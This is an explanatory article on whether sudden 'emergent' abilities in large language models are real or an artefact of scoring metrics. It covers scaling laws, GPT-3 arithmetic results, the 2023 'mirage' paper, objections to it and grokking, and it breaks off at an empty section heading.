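# How AI safety claims about sudden capability jumps changed after the 2023 "mirage" paper on emergent abilities

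## Scaling, benchmarks and the meanings of "emergence"

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger. In 2022, several groups of researchers reported that some abilities did not improve gradually with size as expected. For example, small models could not do three-digit addition or answer questions in Persian, and somewhat larger models were hardly better, but models above a certain size could do these tasks. These became known as "emergent abilities". Writers on AI safety worried that a dangerous ability might appear the same way, with no sign of it in smaller models. In April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, researchers at Stanford University, published "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", which traced most of the reported jumps to the way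 researchers had scored the answers. How much this affected the safety argument depends on what people had claimed in 2022, because their claims differed.

### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average. Long numbers are split into tokens irregularly, and the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) lists this among the reasons GPT-3 was poor at sums with large numbers.

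One of OpenAI's sample problems is "What is 556 plus 497?" Suppose the model handles the answer, 1053, as two tokens, "105" and "3". Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "105" a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7. If it gave a probability of one in twenty, the loss is about 3, and if it gave a probability of 1, the loss is zero. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and the model is trained to reduce it.

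A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. OpenAI counted an arithmetic answer as correct only if it was exactly right. Under that rule, if the correct answer is 1053, then 1052 scores zero, the same as an unrelated word. Loss can reflect partial progress. If a model raises the probability of the final "3" from 1% to 20%, its loss falls considerably, even though it will still get the sum wrong most of the time.

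Scale means the size of the training effort: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of text and the amount of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is a ten-million-fold increase. A relation of this kind is a scaling law. Its basic form is

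L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the scale, L∞ is a floor below which the loss never goes, A is a constant that researchers fit to the data, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. If one plots the loss above the floor against scale, with both axes logarithmic, the result is a straight line of slope −α. The exponent is small for language models. With α at 0.05, for instance, ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. The ingredients also have to grow together, because a small model cannot absorb more text and a large one with too little text stays undertrained.

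Nobody has a settled explanation of why loss behaves like this, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists it as an open question. The slope can differ between experimental settings, so the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is right to call the law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. The law has still been useful. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 and smaller models in the same family, it extended the known trend by two orders of magnitude and saw only a slight deviation from it.

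### Three-digit addition

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is also the source of an example that recurs throughout this debate. OpenAI trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave each one 2,000 addition problems with numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. Solved examples preceded each problem (few-shot prompting). The percentages of correct answers appear below, beside the same models' scores on TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions.

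| Model | Three-digit addition (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (125 million parameters) | 0.15 | 7.0 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 16.3 |
| Large | 0.30 | 26.5 |
| XL | 0.55 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 71.2 |

Trivia scores climb with each increase in model size, but addition scores stay near zero up to 6.7 billion parameters. Out of 2,000 sums, the smallest model got 3 right, the 6.7-billion model 18, the next model 168 and the largest about 1,600. Extrapolating from the first six scores would have given a forecast of a few per cent for the largest model. Memorisation does not explain the result. OpenAI searched the training text for the addition problems and found only 17 of the 2,000, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, the kind of mistake a system makes when it is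 attempting the sum. However, the series has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from these figures how steeply scores rose within that gap.

Meanwhile, the same models' loss kept falling along its straight line. Both can happen because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared this to weather, where a season's average temperature is fairly easy to forecast and a given day's temperature is much harder to predict.

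### What the 2022 papers claimed

Ganguli and his co-authors worked at the AI company Anthropic and wrote for policymakers as much as for engineers. They argued that large models' overall performance is predictable but their specific abilities and outputs are not, and Anthropic made the same contrast in plainer words in a memo. This unpredictability included more than sudden jumps. A model accepts any input, so it may have abilities that nobody has thought to ask for. Its outputs are also hard to predict, even when the input is fixed.

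They gave three examples of the jumps themselves. The first was GPT-3's addition. The second was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing yields 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The third came from Google models that write computer programs, where the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model doubled in size. This is a much weaker example than the addition because the share started well above zero and only about doubled.

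"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" illustrated hidden abilities with an experiment in which language models read descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and predicted who would reoffend. The models had not been built for this task, and the team thought no language model should do it. Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 63% for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts had used, reached 66%. When the description included the defendant's race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants 2.2 times as often as for white ones.

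The conclusion for policy started from incentives. Predictable loss makes a big training run a fairly safe investment, so more companies will build such models, and they will do so without knowing what the models will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues made five recommendations:

- public computing resources for universities, so that people outside the companies can study large models (training one like GPT-3 cost one to ten million dollars, they noted, against five billion for building the Large Hadron Collider);
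- more "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour before release;
- new forms of oversight, from voluntary industry standards to legislation;
- better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for abilities nobody has listed;
- research into abrupt jumps, including whether any leading indicator shows that one is about to occur.

The first four would make sense even if every ability improved smoothly, because they respond to the openness of the models and the speed of the industry. Only the fifth depends on sudden jumps. The team did not count how often those jumps occurred, but its impression from experience was that they appeared in a minority of tasks and were "not especially rare".

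A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed some two dozen abilities and techniques from published results, each with the scale at which it first worked. Three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, were listed at 13 billion parameters. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, the score stays at the level of random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance.

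From the definition they inferred that nobody could predict such abilities "by simply extrapolating" from smaller models. This is true in the sense that if the small models all score zero, a line through their scores stays at zero. But some other measurement of the small models might still have revealed the ability. In an explainer on the dispute, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the paper makes clear that both matter. A skill that grew steadily from nothing would fit the definition as worded.

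The catalogue's best case for real unpredictability is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at full size. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested building a different type. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model without that redesign, and it beat chance. The researchers who knew GPT-3 best had therefore misjudged the effect of more scale.

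Wei and colleagues did not regard the thresholds as fixed properties of the abilities. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks that the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, had failed, perhaps because of better training data. The model size needed for addition has since fallen too. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5% and 100% of simple addition problems right, whereas GPT-3 models of similar size had scored close to zero on three-digit sums.

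"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) raised the objection that the mirage paper made famous a year later. It warned that metrics requiring an exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and it extended the concern to arithmetic, where a nearly correct answer earns no credit. It also reported that, on six of its emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving among small models whose scores had not moved. It still called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", for two reasons. Some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the model picks from a few options and there is no long answer to get nearly right. And the smooth loss did not show at what scale the score would rise sharply. The 2023 paper gave the same objection far more weight.

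The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, company teams, non-profit organisations and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether from misuse or from systems that people can no longer control. Ganguli's team at Anthropic belonged to it, but Wei and colleagues mostly wrote from outside it. Nine of the group's sixteen members were at Google Research and three at its sister laboratory DeepMind. Their paper is a survey about performance on language tasks, with about a page on "emergent risks". That passage mentions inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content as risks that might exist only in future models.

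### Three senses of one word

Part of the confusion that followed comes from the word itself, which was in use long before anyone trained a language model.

In the study of complex systems, emergence refers to behaviour of a whole, such as an ant colony or a market, that is hard to work out from its parts. CSET pointed out that everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense, because engineers write the training procedure, not the abilities themselves. Benchmark scores cannot confirm or refute this claim.

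In a second sense, emergence is a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought it into the discussion of AI safety in a 2022 essay, and Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition from his. The definition does not specify how quickly the change happens. To use an example from CSET, a professional basketball player can do things that he could not do at age five, and he got there through years of small improvements.

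In the third sense, the one in dispute, an emergent ability appears both sharply and unpredictably at some scale. Wei and colleagues catalogued abilities of this kind, and the reanalysis challenged their findings. People switched between the three senses without noticing. The American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills", which matches none of them.

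Even within the third sense, sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties. Water turns to steam abruptly, but at a known temperature. The reoffending experiment produced a surprise without a sharp jump. Accuracy rose with model size, and the surprise was that a program trained to continue text could do the task at all, which nobody would have learned without testing it.

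## How the choice of metric creates or removes a jump

In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer described attending a lecture on emergent abilities and noticing that many of them seemed to depend on very specific ways of scoring the models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that a model's chance of getting any single token right rises smoothly with scale, and that the scoring rule turns this smooth rise into an apparent jump. Wei and colleagues had considered the same idea a year earlier and judged it incomplete. Schaeffer and his colleagues worked out the curve the idea predicts and compared it with the performance of real models.

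### From loss to score

The argument begins with a scaling law. If N is the number of parameters, the loss per token falls as

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is the model size at which the loss equals 1, and α is a negative number, so the loss shrinks as N grows. (This is the formula from the previous section without the floor, and with the minus sign moved inside α.)

Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, working backwards gives p, the chance that the model produces the correct token:

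p = exp(−loss(N))

Now take an answer that is L tokens long and a metric that gives credit only for an exact match. If every token has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, then the chance of getting all L right is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

Another metric counts the wrong tokens. On average there are

wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

Both formulas describe the same model giving the same answers. Plotted against p, the number of wrong tokens is a straight line, while the exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. Here are the figures for an answer of five tokens:

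| Loss per token | Chance p of a correct token | Model size (smallest = 1) | Exact match (%) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 11 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 131 | 59 | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the average answer has one fewer wrong token. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 3 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The first gain is a thirteenfold increase, but it barely shows on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With ten tokens, even a p of 0.7 gives an exact-match score under 3%.

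When an answer is one token long and the model gives the correct token probability p, the expected exact-match score is p and the expected number of wrong tokens is 1 − p, so switching between the two metrics does not make the curve smoother. Brando Miranda, the paper's second author, argued in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) that some sharpness should appear even with one-token answers, because p is an exponential function of the loss. If he is right, counting wrong tokens would not remove that sharpness.

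The model sizes in the table assume that α is −0.5, so quadrupling the parameters halves the loss. With the exponent of 0.05 from the previous section, which is closer to what researchers measure on ordinary text, going from the top row to the bottom one would take a model more than a billion trillion times larger. The published jumps happened over a few doublings or, at most, a factor of about a hundred. For the formula to reproduce them, the loss on a particular task's answers has to fall much faster than the average loss on text.

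Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration. Their argument requires the loss on the task's own answers to fall smoothly, but not to follow that exact form. The scaling laws do not guarantee a smooth fall on a given task, because they describe average loss over all kinds of text. The assumption is plausible for many tasks, but researchers have to check it for each one.

The formula also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, though the team states in a footnote that they are not. Suppose a model gets every token right in half of its five-token sums and every token wrong in the other half. Its p is 0.5, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 3.1%, but the true score is 50%. In an appendix, the team also concedes that the error rate varies from token to token, and calls one step of the derivation "an approximation that would make most mathematicians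 cry". They defend the formula by arguing that its curves have roughly the same shape as the published ones.

OpenAI's three-digit addition scores from the previous section allow a rough check. If each answer had three tokens, p would be the cube root of the exact-match score, or about 0.11 for the smallest model, 0.21 at 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the exact-match score rose ninefold while p only doubled. But p had also only doubled over the previous fiftyfold increase in size, so it still rose faster after 6.7 billion parameters. The calculation is crude, since GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens irregularly and some answers have four digits, but it suggests that exact match exaggerated this jump without creating all of it.

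### Multiple choice and the Brier score

Long answers cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. Wei and colleagues had cited this as a reason to think that the metric did not fully explain the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the usual multiple-choice score is discontinuous. The model scores 1 on a question if it gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% raises the score from 0 to 1.

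The "mirage" paper used the Brier score as an alternative, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. With two possible outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A lower score is better. The model at 49% scores 0.26 and the model at 51% scores 0.24, so crossing 50% changes the score only slightly.

For questions with more options, one takes the difference between the model's probability and the truth for each option (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), squares the differences and adds them up. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), a later study that tested the metric explanation on other models, writes this as

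Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

where N is now the number of questions, yᵢⱼ is 1 if option j is the correct answer to question i and 0 if it is not, and ŷᵢⱼ is the model's probability for that option. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75.

The step from 0 to 1 happens on a single question, but a benchmark averages over many. If easy questions switch from 0 to 1 in small models and hard ones switch in large models, the average rises gradually even under the discontinuous rule. The benchmark score jumps only if many questions switch at about the same scale. They do in the 2023 paper's illustration because it gives every question the same p, but real questions vary in difficulty.

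### Too few questions and too few models

The metric is the main cause in the 2023 account, and two failings in how researchers collected their data make its effect worse.

A shortage of test questions can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Scores on a 100-question test come in steps of 1%, so the test cannot show a true score of 0.24%. A model at that level has a 78% chance of getting every question wrong, and the researcher will then record that it lacks the ability. With 2,000 questions, the same model would get about five right on average, and the chance of a zero would fall below 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution and compare it to estimating a coin's bias from very few flips. Counting wrong tokens is less affected, because 100 five-token answers give 500 observations and a token error rate of 70% is easy to tell from one of 50%.

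OpenAI's addition test did not have this problem because it used 2,000 sums. The table of results, unlike the chart, showed that the small models' scores were above zero and, with one exception, rose with model size.

The other problem is that developers train few large models, because each is expensive. If the score rises between two sizes and nobody trained a model in between, the chart shows a low point and a high point joined by a steep line, as it does between the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

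The paper therefore advises that researchers who want to forecast how a score will change with scale should probably use a continuous metric, and that those who prefer exact match may need a lot of test data to measure small models accurately. In his interview with AIhub, Miranda made a comparison with school exams, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit and nobody concludes that the pupil cannot do mathematics. Wei had already objected in 2023, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that someone who asks for a sum wants the right answer.

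### Arithmetic with the GPT-3 family

To test the explanation, the Stanford team needed models it could query directly. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and to InstructGPT, a version trained further to follow instructions. In March 2023 four sizes were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team had them multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples before each problem.

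It then scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance, the smallest number of token replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If each digit is a token and the correct answer is 1053, then 1052, which has one wrong digit, and 153, which lacks a digit, are each one edit away. The formula for wrong tokens given above approximates this distance but ignores missing and extra tokens.

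Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply at the largest model, but under token edit distance they improved steadily across the four model sizes. The experiment's best feature is that both metrics scored the same answers, so the difference could only come from the scoring.

The team also generated more problems to see whether the small models' scores were really zero. With the larger test sets, all four models did better than chance on both tasks even under exact match. The paper does not report how many problems the team added.

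The formulas also predict that each extra digit in the answer will multiply the exact-match score by roughly the same factor below 1 and add a roughly constant amount to the edit distance. Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns, approximately. These patterns are better evidence for the formulas than the smooth curves are, because many explanations would allow some metric to rise smoothly, but few would predict how exact match declines with length.

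The evidence for smoothness itself is weaker. The fourth model is 26 times the size of the third. Wei's 2022 list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, places the emergence of four- and five-digit addition at the fourth model, which has 175 billion parameters. Because no model falls inside the gap, a line through the four points can look smooth even if performance changes sharply there. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects that the mirage paper compares its formula with the data only by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

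According to the same survey, token edit distance may be a poor measure of arithmetic. It does not measure how close a number is to the right one. If the right answer is 1053, then 9053 and 1052 are both one edit away, although the first is wrong by 8,000 and the second by 1. A low distance also does not necessarily mean that the model is about to succeed. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance was only weakly correlated with exact match on a task in which the model unscrambles the letters of a word. These criticisms do not undermine the experiment's narrower result that the same set of answers can produce a jump or a slope depending on the metric.

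### Rescoring BIG-Bench

Arithmetic was only one example, and it suited the theory because its answers are strings of digits. To test the theory more widely, the team used BIG-Bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), a public collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the claimed emergent abilities. Most of the models with published BIG-Bench results were private, so the team worked mainly from the published scores.

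Its reasoning was that a real ability should show itself under any reasonable metric. If the metric produces the jumps, they should cluster under a few metrics, whatever the task or the model. To find candidates, the team used a measure that BIG-Bench's creators had devised, the emergence score:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared difference between neighbouring models)

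The emergence score divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical step from one model to the next. It is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result does. Four models that score 1%, 2%, 3% and 90%, in order of size, get an emergence score of 89, because the gap is 89 points and the typical step is 1 point. Four models that climb evenly from 5% to 90% get about 3.

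At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks had any case that looked emergent by this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is rough, and the 2025 survey calls their criteria for emergence debatable. Most people would see a jump at the end of the scores 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, but the measure gives them only 8.5 because the earlier steps are already fairly large.

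The team therefore repeated the count with Wei's hand-compiled list of 67 BIG-Bench tasks, which gives the model at which each ability appeared. The abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The paper's most quoted figure, 92%, is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks have exact match or multiple choice as their preferred metric, which the paper does not report. If most do, then most emergent abilities would appear under those metrics even if the metrics did not cause them. The team's partial answer is that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics, so a jump that reflected the model's ability could also have shown up under the others. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker than showing, task by task, that the jump vanishes under another metric.

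They could do this for one family of models, Google's LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench makes available. When they took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice score and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. This counts against the view that only long answers produce artificial jumps. But the number of cases was probably small, because Wei's list includes only eight BIG-Bench tasks for LaMDA, and at least one of those, word unscrambling, asks for a written answer rather than a choice between options.

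BIG-Bench also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a researcher who searches every combination should expect to find a few striking curves by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million. Their own figures multiply to 88,000, which is still enough to support the argument.

### Making jumps in image models

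The last test tried to create a jump rather than remove one. As far as the team knew, nobody had reported emergent abilities in models that process images, and researchers in that field tended to use gentler metrics. If harsh scoring creates jumps, applying it to image models should produce one.

The team trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then try to rebuild it, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The team then defined a new metric, the share of test images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With some cutoffs, small networks scored almost zero and scores rose abruptly for larger ones. The curve resembled a published one for a BIG-Bench task about the periodic table.

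In two other experiments, the team imitated exact match more closely. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify handwritten characters, and convolutional networks, an older design for images, to classify handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose without any surprising jump, but sharp rises appeared when the team gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. In the digit experiment, the effect was strongest when the chart included only a few network sizes, which supports the claim that sparse sampling makes jumps look steeper.

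These experiments prove that the choice of metric can make a jump appear, but not that it produced any particular jump reported in a language model. They are a reason to treat reported jumps with caution, though some may reflect sudden changes in capability.

### How strong a conclusion

Schaeffer and colleagues phrased their conclusion in different ways, sometimes within the same document. In the May 2023 preprint, they write that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. Further down the same page, they emphasise that they are disputing previously published claims, and that the paper should not be taken to mean that language models cannot display such abilities.

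Schaeffer and colleagues changed the strong sentence before the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, where it won an outstanding paper award. In the final version, they write that metric choice is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In the preprint, they had also set their theory against a rival one, that the scaling law itself can bend at certain points, making some jumps real. In the final version, they grant that both theories could be true.

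According to a new limitations section in the mirage paper, nobody outside Google and DeepMind could rescore the answers from PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla because the models were private. Much of the evidence came from these models. Wei's list credits 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks to PaLM and a further 51 tasks, from the MMLU exam questions, to Chinchilla. The team directly rescored two arithmetic tasks and some of LaMDA's results, and drew conclusions about the rest only from the pattern in the metrics. Another limitation is that human judgement may have thresholds of its own, in which case a harsh metric might sometimes be the right one.

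Schaeffer was less guarded in public, telling Stanford HAI ten days after the preprint came out that "once you investigate by changing the metrics, the mirage disappears." In its experiments, the team had changed the metric for existing models whose answers it could see, but had not used small models to forecast a larger model's score before testing it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a related criticism in Quanta Magazine (2024), saying that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

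## Objections to the reanalysis: all-or-nothing tasks and jumps that remain

Critics of the mirage paper mostly accepted its arithmetic. Some replied that a jump under an all-or-nothing metric still matters because it measures what people want from the model. Others argued that certain jumps persist even when the metric gives partial credit.

### When only a correct answer is useful

In his 2023 reply, Wei pointed out that people who ask for a sum want the right answer. An answer of 37 to 15 plus 23 may be closer to the truth than −2.591, but Wei thought any scheme for rewarding the near miss would be arbitrary. He added that because researchers work to raise benchmark scores, a benchmark should score the behaviour they want.

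He also answered the complaint that jumps come from testing too few model sizes. He granted that a model with 1,000,001 parameters is unlikely to succeed where one with 1,000,000 fails, so the curve may well be smooth if researchers train enough intermediate sizes. But extending the flat part of the curve would still give the wrong forecast. He noted that some of GPT-4's losses were predictable from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from a model trained with half the computation.

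Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, stated the objection more clearly in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He compared a language model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepted that many abrupt jumps in performance disappear under another metric. But he denied that this makes all emergent abilities a mirage, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a long series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest.

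The effect is stronger than in the five-token sums of the previous section. Suppose a task has 100 steps and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% per step it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Someone who tested single steps would see a good model getting slightly better, while someone who needed the whole task done would see a useless model become a useful one. (Real steps are not independent, and a model that checks its own work can recover from some mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the effect for such a model.)

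Even when only completing the whole task matters, the same calculation offers a way to forecast the jump. To complete half of the 100-step tasks, a model needs to get about 99.3% of the steps right. If the error rate per step falls steadily among small models, researchers can extend that trend to estimate the scale at which a model will reach 99.3%, before any model completes a useful share of the tasks.

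Wei agreed with this in principle. He wrote that a smooth measure that predicted the strict score would be "very significant", but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one, and that the loss curves in his own 2022 paper had not been enough. He proposed testing the idea by using small models to predict a large model's loss, then converting that loss into an exact-match score.

Barak's argument raises a further difficulty for such forecasts, because researchers must know a task's steps to make them. When the task is adding numbers, the digits are an obvious choice. For a harder problem, researchers may not know which simpler skills it combines until somebody has solved it, which is too late for a warning. In that case, Barak argued, even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may not tell us which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation cannot. The 2023 experiments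 do not answer this objection, because they used tasks whose parts were already known.

### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Alex Tamkin, then a research scientist at Anthropic, raised the other objection in Quanta Magazine, saying, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He praised the Stanford team for separating multistep tasks into their components, but said there were still discontinuities in the literature with one-step predictions and continuous metrics. The article does not give his examples. Wei had offered an example from BIG-Bench, a task of transcribing text into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink that breaks from the earlier trend.

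Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University collected more systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, rather than model size.

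On eight of the benchmarks, including TriviaQA and tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam benchmark (C-Eval), a set of mathematical word problems (GSM8K), and the Chinese translation of GSM8K. Models of all three sizes followed the same curve of score against loss, so size made little difference except through its effect on the loss.

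Du and colleagues repeated the measurement on MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but the team argued that this did not reflect any knowledge of the answers. On a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly, a model can lower its Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 without using the question, by giving every option a probability of 0.25 instead of always giving option A a probability of 1. The models scored below 0.75, and so beat guessing, only once their loss had fallen below the threshold.

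Du and colleagues then applied this reasoning to the LaMDA results in the mirage paper, where jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. The published scores looked too low for the usual formula, so they suspected that the Stanford team had divided by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest model did better. Most of the smooth improvement in those charts would then have occurred among models that did no better than chance, which would weaken one of the better pieces of evidence for the metric explanation.

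A loss threshold implies a size threshold. If the amount of training text is fixed and the loss follows the scaling law from the first section, with its floor L∞ and with the constant A written as N₀^α, then a model reaches the threshold η when its number of parameters is

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The model scores at chance up to this size, and its score rises beyond it. The exponent makes the size hard to estimate. With α at 0.05, as in the earlier example, 1/α is 20, so a 5% error in the gap between η and L∞ changes the predicted size by a factor of about 2.7. Even someone who knew roughly what loss an ability required could be far off about the model size needed to reach it.

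The results are better evidence that the improvement was unpredictable than that it was sudden. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, but nothing in the scores before it indicated that they would rise. The team also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens of text. All of them scored close to chance on the four difficult benchmarks, so a researcher with only those scores would have had no trend to extrapolate.

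The evidence has gaps. The team did not try continuous metrics on the word problems, where an answer takes several steps and Barak's compounding errors could explain the flat stretch. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way. The team found the threshold by training models past it, which does not help predict the threshold for a new task.

Du and colleagues think models improved later on four of the benchmarks because those benchmarks are harder. The delay probably doesn't come from having to learn the multiple-choice format, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

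### Sudden changes within one training run

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. The best-known case is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on problems such as division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and held back some problems for testing. The networks soon answered the training problems perfectly but did no better than chance on the others. Much later, their accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the delay at thousands of passes through the training data.

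According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), grokking often looks striking because people plot accuracy, and it looks less remarkable in plots of the loss. But a continuous metric does not always remove the jump. Barak and his co-authors trained networks on parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions is odd or even. Both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly. The network's weights on the relevant positions changed more gradually, but seeing that progress required knowing which weights to inspect.

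Induction heads are an example from language models. An attention head lets a model draw on earlier words in the text, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Schaeffer" was followed by "Miranda" earlier in a document, the head makes "Miranda" more likely the next time "Schaeffer" appears. This requires heads in different layers to work together. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models quickly get better at using earlier text and the loss curve shows a small bump.

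Neither case establishes a jump across model sizes. A chart of grokking tracks one network during training, whereas the charts in Wei's catalogue compare finished models of different sizes. That comparison will show a jump if only the larger models in a family make the sudden gain before their training ends, but not if every model does, because the finished models will then all have the ability. The difference also matters in practice, since a developer can save and test copies of a model during training but cannot test a larger model before it exists.

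Ordinary pretraining provides weaker evidence than the original experiments. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters as they learned five points of English grammar. The models became accurate first on examples whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and later on the rest. This shows a delay between memorising and generalising, but the shift to generalising could still have been gradual.

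### Same design, different luck

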